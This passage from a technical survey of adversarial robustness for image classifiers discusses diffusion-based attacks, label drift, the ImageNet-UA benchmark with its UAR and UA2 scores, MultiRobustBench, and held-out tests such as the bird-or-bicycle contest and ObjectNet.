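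Mao and colleagues also used the method to fine-tune ViT-Huge, a large transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of unlabelled pictures. Clean accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 87.0%, but accuracy on stylised pictures rose from 26.4% to 32.8%. Fine-tuning can therefore substantially improve robustness, at least on an average-case test, without reducing clean accuracy. Unlike the fine-tuning with pivotal tuning, Mao and colleagues' fine-tuning produced new alterations for the current network at every step.

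### Attacks made with diffusion models

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps, often guided by a written description. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to create pictures from text alone. Given the name of an object, their method tries to draw a picture that people would recognise as that object but a classifier would not.

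The diffusion model's many steps make such an attack difficult. Computing the gradient through all of them takes a lot of computation, and the search may lead the diffusion model to produce a picture that no longer fits the text instead of one that fools the classifier. Attacking the unfinished picture at each step takes less, but the direction that fools the classifier keeps shifting as the picture forms, so early changes may have no effect by the end.

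Hu and colleagues give the attack a rough preview. At each step, the model jumps from the unfinished picture $x_t$ to an estimate of the finished one, $g(x_t)$, in one to four large steps. The attack adjusts $x_t$ to raise the classifier's loss on this preview, and the model then takes its next normal step $F$:

$$x_{t-\Delta}=F\Big(\arg\max_{x_t}\ \ell\big(f(g(x_t))\big)\Big).$$

To preserve the meaning, the method also limits how far the image can differ from the one the model would have generated without an attack. It stops adjusting early once the classifier is likely enough to fail on the preview. A version for 3D objects applies the same search to a model that generates shapes, and renders each object from several camera positions.

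When training images are generated from text, the label comes with the description and no photograph needs inverting. But there is no original photograph to compare the result with, so the label's accuracy depends on how well the diffusion model follows the text. Hu and colleagues regard the boundary of a description as ambiguous, and use a hierarchy of labels to decide which of a classifier's answers are errors. In the user study by Christensen and colleagues, participants correctly labeled 85% of the images from a diffusion-based method, five percentage points fewer than for pivotal tuning.

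### Computing cost and label drift

Pivotal tuning takes about five minutes per image, so the 50,000 images for the fine-tuning experiment needed about 174 days of processor time, which a group can divide among many processors. Altering all 1.28 million ImageNet training images once would take about 12 years. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch usually takes 90 passes through the data, so making new alterations for every pass would take around 1,100 years. A program could save and reuse each image's inversion, but it would still have to adjust the generator's weights separately for every image.

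The attack of Dunn and colleagues takes about a minute per image, so a full training run would take more than 200 years. Discrete Adversarial Training is practical because it takes only one attack step and never computes gradients through the generator. It needs 3.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for training with a ten-step pixel attack.

A generative model can alter an image so that it no longer matches its training label. Faster generators would not solve this problem, called label drift. ImageNet has many classes that differ only in small details, including more than a hundred dog breeds and several kinds of crab. Recolouring a crab's tail may make the label misleading in some photographs but not in others.

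A few wrong labels might not do much damage, since ImageNet's own labels already contain many mistakes. But adversarial search selects for wrong labels, because a good classifier has a high loss on an image that has become another class but kept its original label. As the classifier gets better at handling harmless changes, a growing share of the remaining high-loss images may be ones whose class has changed. Training on them would teach the network wrong answers and lower its clean accuracy.

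A strict distance limit reduces the risk, but it also rules out larger changes of pose or shape that leave the class the same. The stopping rule of Poursaeed and colleagues has a similar drawback, because it discards pictures that take more than ten steps to fool the network. Most of the label checks in these experiments used pictures made to fool networks that had not yet trained on such attacks, so they are weak evidence about later stages of training. Judges could label samples from the beginning, middle and end of a training run to show whether the drift gets worse as the classifier improves.

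## ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks barred from training

Hsiung and colleagues tested generalised adversarial training on the same six changes they had used in training. In practice, an attacker may choose a change the developer did not anticipate. The benchmark ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries") therefore tests models on eight attacks that developers are barred from using in training. It comes from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), which took its present form in 2023.

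An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.1% clean accuracy and averages 1.6% under the eight attacks. Adversarial training against pixel changes raises average accuracy under the attacks but lowers clean accuracy. Some newer and larger networks do better on both.

### The rules and the attacks

The attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and can compute how any change to a picture affects the loss. Developers may not block this calculation, because earlier research showed that hiding a network's gradients does not make it robust. They may train on other attacks, random alterations, extra photographs or anything else except the eight test attacks.

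The table describes the attacks. The last column gives the share of attacked pictures that people still labelled correctly.

| Attack | What the program adjusts | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | rings, like those in a cut log, laid over the picture | 91.4 |
| Glitch | sideways shifts of the colours within horizontal bars | 80.2 |
| JPEG | the numbers in which JPEG compression stores the picture | 93.4 |
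| Gabor | patterned noise that covers parts of the picture | 93.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | the colours and borders of polygons laid over the picture | 93.0 |
| Pixel | how strongly each square block blurs into one colour | 92.6 |
| Elastic | small displacements that bend the picture | 92.0 |
| Snow | the brightness of individual snowflakes | 90.0 |

Elastic adapts an older attack called StAdv, and the other seven are new. All eight search over hidden variables, which are numbers that control the pattern rather than the pixels directly. For Wood, these are the inputs to the wave $\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, which draws rings around the point where $u$ and $v$ are zero.

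Snow is easier to follow step by step. The program starts with a grid of zeros and puts numbers at a few positions. A filter spreads each number over the neighbouring pixels to form a flake, and the size of the number sets the flake's intensity. If $\delta$ lists the adjustments to these numbers and $A(x,\delta)$ is the photograph $x$ with the flakes drawn over it, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(A(x,\delta)),y\big).$$

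The norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared adjustments. At medium strength it can be at most 15, so the attack could adjust 225 flakes by 1 each or 25 flakes by 3 each.

The program optimizes the adjustments with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. It brightens or dims a flake over a dog's ear, for example, depending on which would raise the loss. The flakes never move, so the attack can only control how visible each one is.

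Optimising the hidden variables, rather than choosing them at random, lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy on the eight attacks from 55.2% to 1.6%. Gradient search also worked far better than random search. In one comparison, 1,000 random tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite for rotations and shifts, but their attack had only three numbers to set, few enough for a grid search to cover.

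Each attack comes in low, medium and high strength. For Snow, the limits are 10, 15 and 25. Reported scores normally use medium strength.

The benchmark's code also contains eleven other attacks that developers may use to tune their methods, including fog, motion blur, whirlpools, coloured dots, and blocks that slide out of place. Some resemble the eight test attacks, so a developer who tunes on them learns something about the test. Whirlpools bend a picture much as Elastic does, and coloured dots cover it much as Kaleidoscope's polygons do.

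Running the eight attacks takes 740 steps per picture, or 37 million for the full validation set. Each step takes about as much computation as training on one picture, so a full test of a ResNet-50 takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train it for the usual 90 passes through the training set.

### Whether the labels survive

Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label clean and attacked pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The raters chose from a list of labels or marked the picture as too corrupted. The majority answer among four raters was correct for 95.4% of the clean pictures. The paper's eight accuracy figures for attacked pictures average 90.8%, although it gives the average as 91.2%.

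Glitch is the exception, because raters marked 16% of its pictures as corrupted. They rarely marked Elastic, JPEG, Pixel, Snow or Wood pictures as corrupted, but failed to agree on the correct label for about 6% of them, compared with 0.4% of clean pictures. These attacks may therefore have changed the apparent class of a few pictures.

The best network on the benchmark averages 27.7%, so changed labels can explain only a small part of the gap between networks and people. The gap might be narrower on all 1,000 classes, because people would have to tell apart many more species that look alike.

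The result also depends on which network the attacks targeted. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced an early version of this work, points out that attacks distort a picture more when they must fool a stronger defence. Pictures that fool an ordinary ResNet-50 may look almost untouched, while those that fool a robust network could be much harder for people to recognise.

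### UAR, the 2019 score

A score of 40% could be excellent against a severe attack and poor against a mild one. The early version of the benchmark, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, dealt with this by comparing each network with networks trained on the test attack itself. The resulting score is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For a network $M$ and an attack $A$ at six strengths, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

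Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the highest accuracy any of the adversarially trained networks reached at that strength. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance.

For Elastic, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which sum to 402.3. A network that scored 80, 70, 40, 20, 5 and 0% at the same strengths would have a sum of 215 and therefore a UAR of 53, although its average accuracy would be only 36%.

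The attacks differ greatly in difficulty. At the highest strength, the best trained defence reached 64.7% against fog but only 1.1% against a JPEG attack.

UAR also penalises low clean accuracy to some extent. The trained defences score about 85% at the weakest attack strengths, and a network that classifies only 60% of clean images correctly will usually score well below that.

Computing UAR for a new attack requires first training robust networks against it at several strengths. Kang and colleagues did this for ten attacks on ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class, and published the networks. Doing the same on all 1,000 classes would take far more computation.

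Another reason to test several strengths, according to OpenAI, is that a narrow range can reverse the conclusion about which network is more robust. OpenAI also reports that robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another. When researchers trained networks against increasingly large L∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value, robustness to a different kind of pixel attack first rose and then fell.

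### UA2, the 2023 score

The present version of ImageNet-UA covers all 1,000 classes and uses a simpler score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2. This is the plain average of a network's accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

One ResNet-50 was trained against L2 pixel changes, which limit the norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ of the whole change instead of the largest single change. It scored 39.7% on JPEG, 11.9% on Elastic, 19.4% on Wood, 12.2% on Glitch, 0.3% on Kaleidoscope, 9.7% on Pixel, 15.4% on Snow and 2.5% on Gabor. Its UA2, the average of these eight scores, is 13.9%.

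This network fails almost completely on Kaleidoscope, which the average doesn't show. If an attacker could choose the most damaging of the eight attacks for each picture, the network would classify at most 0.3% correctly. UA2 instead measures accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the eight at random and then optimises it.

UA2 needs no specially trained networks for comparison, but it does not show how high a score is achievable. Humans score 91%, which is an upper guide, but nobody knows how close a network could come under these rules.

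The paper gives two different UA2 figures for some models. The ordinary ResNet-50 has 1.6% in one table and 1.0% in another. Repeated tests with different random starting points varied by only about 0.1 points, so chance in the attacks can't explain that gap. Other pairs are 6.1% and 6.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, 27.7% and 27.2% for DINOv2, and 17.7% and 19.1% for the largest ConvNeXt-V2. In each pair, the first figure is the average of the accuracies under the eight attacks, so the comparisons below use it.

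### Clean accuracy and UA2 in one architecture

The table shows the clean accuracy and UA2, in percent, of ResNet-50s trained in different ways. For L2 training, a limit of 5 would let an attacker switch 25 pixel values from 0 to 1, or change every value by about 3 steps out of 255. The last column gives the break-even share, which is the share of pictures that must be attacked before the network is more accurate overall than the ordinary one.

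| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | – |
| L2, limit 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 | 59 |
| L2, limit 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 | 56 |
| L2, limit 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 62 |
| L∞, limit 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 | 59 |
| L∞, limit 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 | 66 |
| L∞, limit 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 72 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 6.1 | 0 |

With both kinds of adversarial training, clean accuracy fell whenever UA2 rose. The loss per point of UA2 gained also grew. Increasing the L2 limit from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points and raised UA2 by only 1.7 points.

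CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels, raised both clean accuracy and UA2. Its UA2 is about the same as with the two mildest forms of adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 9.5 points higher. A method called MoEx did equally well, with 79.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.0%.

Other kinds of augmentation helped much less. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave a ResNet-50 very good results on ImageNet-C, but its UA2 is only 1.8%. The L2-trained network, by contrast, does worse than the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 89.0 against 76.7. It also scored 43.2% when the eight attacks used random hidden variables, twelve points below the ordinary network, but led by twelve points once the attacks were optimised. Average-case tests would therefore favour the ordinary network, even though it nearly always fails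 under optimised attacks.

### Newer and larger networks

Across recent architectures, clean accuracy and UA2 have mostly risen together. ConvNeXt is a family of modern convolutional networks, Swin is a vision transformer, and DINOv2 is a large transformer trained on unlabelled images. The last two networks in the table were adversarially trained.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
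| ConvNeXt-V1, 89 million weights | 83.8 | 9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, 89 million weights | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V1, 198 million weights | 84.3 | 10.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, 198 million weights | 85.8 | 19.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, more labelled data | 87.3 | 19.2 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 15.2 |
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ limit 4/255 | 76.1 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞ limit 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 |

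The ordinary ResNet-50 scores below the first seven networks on both measures. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks. That progress has not brought robustness to pixel-bounded attacks, under which the Swin and ConvNeXt-V2 networks still scored 0.0%.

Their greater robustness could come from size, architecture, training data, pretraining or augmentation, because most of these changed together. Comparing the two ConvNeXt versions at equal size removes the difference in size. The newer version's UA2 is 5.2 points higher at 89 million weights and 8.5 points higher at 198 million. But the newer version adds both self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels, and a new normalisation layer, so either could have caused the gain.

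Extra labelled data seems to have helped clean accuracy more than robustness. With a larger labelled dataset, ConvNeXt-V2-large, which has 198 million weights, gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.1 points on UA2. A larger model doesn't always help either. ConvNeXt-V2-huge scored 86.3% on clean images and 17.7% on UA2, less than ConvNeXt-V2-large.

The trade-off remains when the architecture stays the same. ConvNeXt-base has 89 million weights, so the first row of the table is its vanilla baseline, though the training recipes may differ in other ways. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 7.7 points and raised its UA2 by 12.6. With the same L∞ limit, the ResNet-50 lost 12.2 points of clean accuracy and gained 6.3 points of UA2. The break-even share is 38% for ConvNeXt-base and 66% for the ResNet-50.

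An ordinary ResNet-50 is the wrong baseline for measuring this loss. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base has exactly the same clean accuracy and fourteen times the UA2, so it appears to have gained robustness without losing clean accuracy.

### DINOv2 under a stronger search

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table and lost no clean accuracy to adversarial training, so it is the best evidence that robustness and clean accuracy are compatible, but part of its score may be due to a weak attack.

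Under ordinary projected gradient descent with L∞ limits of 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, DINOv2 scored 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4%. A fourfold increase in the limit should reduce accuracy much more than that, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. The attack had failed to find the changes that fool DINOv2. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy dropped to 0.0% at all three limits, while the ResNet-50's dropped by only three to six points.

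The eight attacks in UA2 also use projected gradient descent. DINOv2 scored 14.3% on JPEG, where the other modern networks without adversarial training scored 0.0%, which suggests that the search may have failed there too. If DINOv2's true JPEG accuracy were zero, its UA2 would be 25.9%, almost equal to the adversarially trained ViT-base's 25.8%. The search may also have missed errors under the other seven attacks. DINOv2's clean accuracy would still be more than nine points higher than the ViT-base's, but its lead in robustness is uncertain until someone repeats the tests with a stronger search.

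### L2 training against L∞ training

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 adversarial training as the baseline for unforeseen attacks, although most research on adversarial training uses L∞ limits. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 limit of 5 had a UA2 of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for the best L∞-trained one, and slightly higher clean accuracy. At the mildest setting, the two gave identical results.

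The L2-trained network's lead over the L∞-trained one at the strong setting comes entirely from the JPEG attack, on which they scored 39.7% and 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%. L∞ training doesn't always leave a network so weak against JPEG, since the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base scored 39.0% and 52.6%.

Results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. In one pair of networks from the same paper, L2 training scored 45.8% and L∞ training 41.5%. In another pair, trained on a far larger set of generated images, L∞ training scored 51.5% and L2 training 51.2%. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, also tested both kinds of training on the eight attacks. Their L∞-trained network averaged 51.4% and their L2-trained one 49.6%, although the L2-trained network had higher clean accuracy (91.1% compared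 with 85.5%). L2 training is therefore a sensible baseline for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but there is little evidence that it generalises better everywhere.

### Methods designed for unseen attacks

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on perceptual distance. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100 with a ResNet-50. Ordinary training gave 88.7% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 3.2%, while perceptual training gave 75.0% and 26.2%. The best L2-trained network did worse than perceptual training on both measures, with 71.6% and 25.0%. Perceptual training with an added penalty on variation in the network's internal features had a higher UA2, 29.5%, but lower clean accuracy, 69.4%.

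On CIFAR-10, adversarial training worked better when combined with PixMix, an augmentation method that blends photographs with complex patterns such as fractals. Adding PixMix to L∞ training with a limit of 4/255 raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4% and UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. A smaller network trained with PixMix alone had 95.1% clean accuracy but a UA2 of only 15.0%. Nobody seems to have reported results for the combination on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether augmentation would recover part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses there.

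In their 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues offer some theory about when robustness carries over from one attack to another. Let $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ be a network's average losses under two attacks, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the average distances by which the attacks can move its raw output scores. Then, with high probability,

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le M(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)+D,$$

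where $M$ depends on the loss function and $D$ shrinks as the number of pictures grows. Training can reduce the right-hand side by penalising the movement that a known attack causes. But the inequality only limits the difference between the two losses, so a network could satisfy it by becoming worse under both attacks.

In their CIFAR-10 results, adding the penalty to L2 training lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised the average over the eight attacks by 2.1. They also tested a version that takes less compute, which penalises movement under random noise. On the L∞-trained network, it raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3% but slightly lowered accuracy under Elastic, which derives from StAdv. It also lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and the average over the eight attacks by 0.6. Whether this method appears to improve unforeseen robustness therefore depends on which attacks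 the test includes.

*Position* (2024), which surveys open problems in this area, describes the same trade-off for an earlier penalty. Strengthening that penalty improved robustness to unseen attacks but lowered clean accuracy. The paper also lists the computation needed to run many strong attacks as an obstacle.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the attacks have the same names. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses attacks from the early benchmark on CIFAR-10, but only up to the third of the six strengths. A network trained on Elastic scores 72.1% against that attack at the third strength and 27.8% at the sixth. A method can therefore look robust in such a test and fail at the higher strengths, which do the most to make UAR difficult.

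### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) combines the range of strengths in UAR with a separate score for the worst attack. It tests 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include pixel changes, recolouring, bending, JPEG changes and changes limited by perceptual distance.

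Their training rules are looser than ImageNet-UA's. Each network has a "knowledge set" of the attacks its developers used, which may include some of the test attacks but not all. The leaderboard shows how much of the test each knowledge set covered, which was between 0.6% and 11.6% for the leading entries.

The main score, the competitiveness ratio, compares a network's accuracy under each attack with that of a small network trained on that attack. One version averages the ratios over all 180 attacks, and the other takes the lowest:

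$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Here acc is the tested network's accuracy under attack $P$, and acc* is the specially trained network's. The best average ratio is 67.8, but the best worst-case ratio is 3.3. Even the network with the best worst-case ratio classifies at most 3.3% of pictures correctly under its most damaging attack, while random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would get 10%.

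Clean accuracy relates differently to the average and worst-case ratios. The two networks with the highest average ratios have 88.9% and 91.8% clean accuracy, so a network can have a high average without losing much clean accuracy. The three with the highest worst-case ratios have only 71.6% to 72.5%, the lowest of all 16. Sixteen differently trained networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that the clean accuracy lost to robustness depends partly on whether a benchmark reports an average, as UA2 does, or a minimum.

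Unlike most of the ImageNet-UA comparisons, Dai and colleagues also varied one factor at a time. With the same perceptual adversarial training, the smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had better clean accuracy and better ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy and the average ratio but barely changed the worst-case ratio. The finding on size makes it less likely that size alone explains the newer ImageNet networks' UA2, though results on such small images may not carry over.

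There is no ImageNet version of MultiRobustBench, because running 180 attacks on large pictures takes too much computation.

### Overlays, public code and trust

ImageNet-UA tests only some kinds of semantic change. Wood, Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Snow draw something over the photograph. Glitch, JPEG and Pixel imitate file damage or a loss of quality, and Elastic warps the picture. None of them changes the viewpoint, the direction of the light or details of the object, such as the length of a dog's coat, and hue appears only among the eleven attacks for tuning. A network with a high UA2 might still fail on the viewpoint changes that Ruan and colleagues rendered or the details that Christensen and colleagues altered with a generator.

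The attacks differ enough from pixel noise to make the test informative, and the developers of older networks such as the ordinary ResNet-50 could not have trained on them. Developers of new networks, however, could break the ban without reporting it. Kaufmann and colleagues published the code for all their attacks, and the code for the early version includes a script for adversarial training against Elastic, Fog, Gabor and Snow. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues openly trained networks on the eight attacks to study how robustness transfers between them.

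A developer can also break the ban without training on the attacks, for example by training twenty networks, running the eight attacks on each and publishing the one that does best. Contests in which new attackers try to fool a finished network avoid this problem. For a fixed benchmark, a partial check would be to run the eleven tuning attacks too, since a network trained on the eight would probably do much better on those than on the eleven.

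## The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest and other held-out tests

Developers cannot train a classifier on attacks invented after it is finished. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this principle, in which attackers study a finished classifier and then try to fool it with any picture they like. The full contest appears never to have started. Its rules are still of interest because, unlike any of the benchmarks described so far, they set a minimum for clean accuracy.

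### Birds, bicycles and human judges

The classifier labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Brown and colleagues chose this task because people find it easy and ordinary networks can label unaltered photographs perfectly, but hand-written rules are unlikely to solve it. Having only two, very different classes also leaves little room for the disputes over similar species that make some ImageNet labels unreliable.

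*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers may take photographs, render 3D models, combine pictures in editing software or use an image generator. Attackers also receive the classifier's weights and code, so a team can test as many pictures as it likes on its own copy, although it may submit only ten a day.

At least three people then label each submitted picture. The picture counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two classes and not the other, so a bird riding a bicycle is invalid. The object must fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It must not be a toy, drawing or sculpture, though a photorealistic rendering is allowed.

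Requiring labellers to be unanimous protects defenders from pictures whose class has changed, but it also rejects some valid attacks. If each of three labellers independently accepted an unusual but valid picture 90% of the time, the rule would reject 27% of such pictures. Most papers on unrestricted attacks have no comparable rule. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common framework for having people judge such images.

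A single confident mistake on a valid picture breaks a defence. Every few weeks, the organisers would offer a small prize to the first team to break each of the most promising defences. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the total prize money, after a review board had rechecked every picture that the labellers rejected.

### Abstention and the clean-accuracy floor

Brown and colleagues require 80% accuracy on a private set of clean photographs. Without this rule, a useless classifier could win the prize by abstaining on every picture, because it would never make a confident mistake. If the set were public, a classifier could memorise it, answer only on those photographs and abstain on everything else. A team might also learn about the private set by submitting many slightly different classifiers, so the organisers reserve the right to run further tests.

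The proposal states this floor in three ways that are not equivalent. Let $c$, $w$ and $b$ be the shares of clean photographs that a classifier gets right, gets wrong and abstains on. One passage requires $c\ge0.8$, another requires $b\le0.2$, and a third requires "perfect accuracy on 80%" of the set, which seems to mean $c\ge0.8$ and $w=0$. A classifier with 70% right, 15% wrong and 15% abstentions would meet only the second requirement. One with 85% right, 5% wrong and 10% abstentions would meet the first two, but it would have to abstain on its mistakes to meet the third.

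Ordinary networks label nearly all clean birds and bicycles correctly, so even under the strictest version a defence could lose 20 points of clean accuracy and still qualify. On ImageNet, by contrast, an 80% floor would exclude the ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.1%, so a useful floor would have to be relative, for example no more than one point below the standard baseline.

The winner could also have zero robust accuracy in the usual sense, because a defence may abstain on every attacked picture. Brown and colleagues accept this because they want to eliminate confident mistakes, such as a self-driving car's vision system classifying an occupied road as empty with high confidence. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* describes another contest that year with the opposite rule: any legitimate picture that a network fails to classify counts as a success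 for the attacker. This makes abstaining on everything the worst possible strategy, but it also gives a network no credit for abstaining when it is uncertain.

### The warm-up

Before inviting live attackers, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One was the grid search over rotations and shifts used by Engstrom and colleagues. Another, SPSA, estimates the gradient by making small changes to a picture and measuring how the network's probabilities change. A third, the boundary attack, uses only the network's predicted class and moves along the border between the two classes.

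The table gives the percentage scores from the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The scores are for 80% coverage, so a network may abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Network | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotation and shift | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
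| TRADESv2 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both ordinary networks failed almost completely under the pixel attacks, as did two small networks on a simpler task with handwritten digits. One of the small networks had been adversarially trained, and it scored 19.6% under SPSA and zero under the other two attacks. TRADESv2, by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, came close to a perfect score in January 2019. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes its method, a version of TRADES adapted to rotations and shifts. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry that got a perfect score that December.

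Clean accuracy could have dropped substantially even though these scores seem to show robustness without any loss. A network with 100% accuracy at 80% coverage might be wrong on all of the remaining 20% of images, so its ordinary clean accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

Fixed attacks are also easy to defeat without making a network robust. Brown and colleagues demonstrate this with a mock defence that adds a little random noise to each picture and rounds the network's probabilities to 0 or 1. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding hides the small changes in probability that SPSA relies on. The defence stops both attacks completely, but it doesn't stop the rotations in this way, because a grid search tries them all.

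Perfect scores on about 1,000 pictures also fall far short of the contest's standard, under which a single mistake is enough to break a network. A network with an error rate of around 0.3% could still get a perfect score on that many pictures, but an attacker who ran a million similar pictures through it would find about 3,000 that it got wrong.

In April 2020 the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to the status note preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The repository last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* still listed that date in December 2025. There is no record of a launch, so no defence ever faced the live attackers that the rules were written for.

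### Four other ways to hold out a test

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 50,000 photographs that nobody may use for training. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest at the computer vision conference CVPR in which teams tried to fool ImageNet networks. For *Shift happens*, a 2022 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, the organisers collected new tests from other researchers. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) contains ImageNet validation images distorted in ways that are unlikely to appear in training images from the web.

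| Test | Who chooses the changes | What is secret | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-or-bicycle contest | live attackers | the clean test set | at least 80% required |
| ObjectNet | a random draw | nothing, but training is banned | reported, no minimum |
| CVPR 2021 contest | competing attackers | the final images and the target networks | 100% by selection |
| Shift Happens | contributing researchers | nothing | depends on the contribution |
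| LAION-C | its designers | nothing, but its designers ask developers not to train on it | reported, no minimum |

### ObjectNet

Paid workers took the photographs for ObjectNet in their own homes. A program randomly selected the room, how to turn the object and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at an angle. A chair might therefore lie on its back in a bathroom, where few people would choose to photograph it.

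Six ImageNet networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes. Scores differed by 15 to 20 points between the easiest and hardest settings for each of room, rotation and viewpoint. The networks with higher clean accuracy also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores did not close.

Part of the gap may have another cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that the test applies networks built to name one object to cluttered scenes that contain several. A network that named the table under a teapot would be marked wrong even if it could recognise the teapot. People reached about 95%, but Barbu and colleagues had asked them which objects were present, an easier question than guessing the one that counts. (Recognising a turned object is also different from judging how far it has turned, which *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests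 in models that combine vision and language.)

### The CVPR 2021 contest

The CVPR organisers picked 15,000 ImageNet validation images that their target networks already labelled correctly. Those networks therefore had 100% clean accuracy on the test images, so the contest can't show whether a robust network had lost clean accuracy.

Contestants practised on 5,000 images, then had seven days to attack a new set of target networks using another 5,000. For the final, the selected teams submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on the last 5,000 images. Five people judged whether each successful attack had preserved the picture's meaning, and rated the quality of the altered image. Each image earned up to one point, or none if most judges thought the meaning had changed.

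After the target networks changed between stages, one team's success rate dropped from 95.1% to 80.0%. This suggests that its attack had depended partly on the original networks, although the new ones were also larger and may have been harder to fool. Another team improved from 46.1% to 76.0% and finished second. The winners scored 2,210 of a possible 5,000 points.

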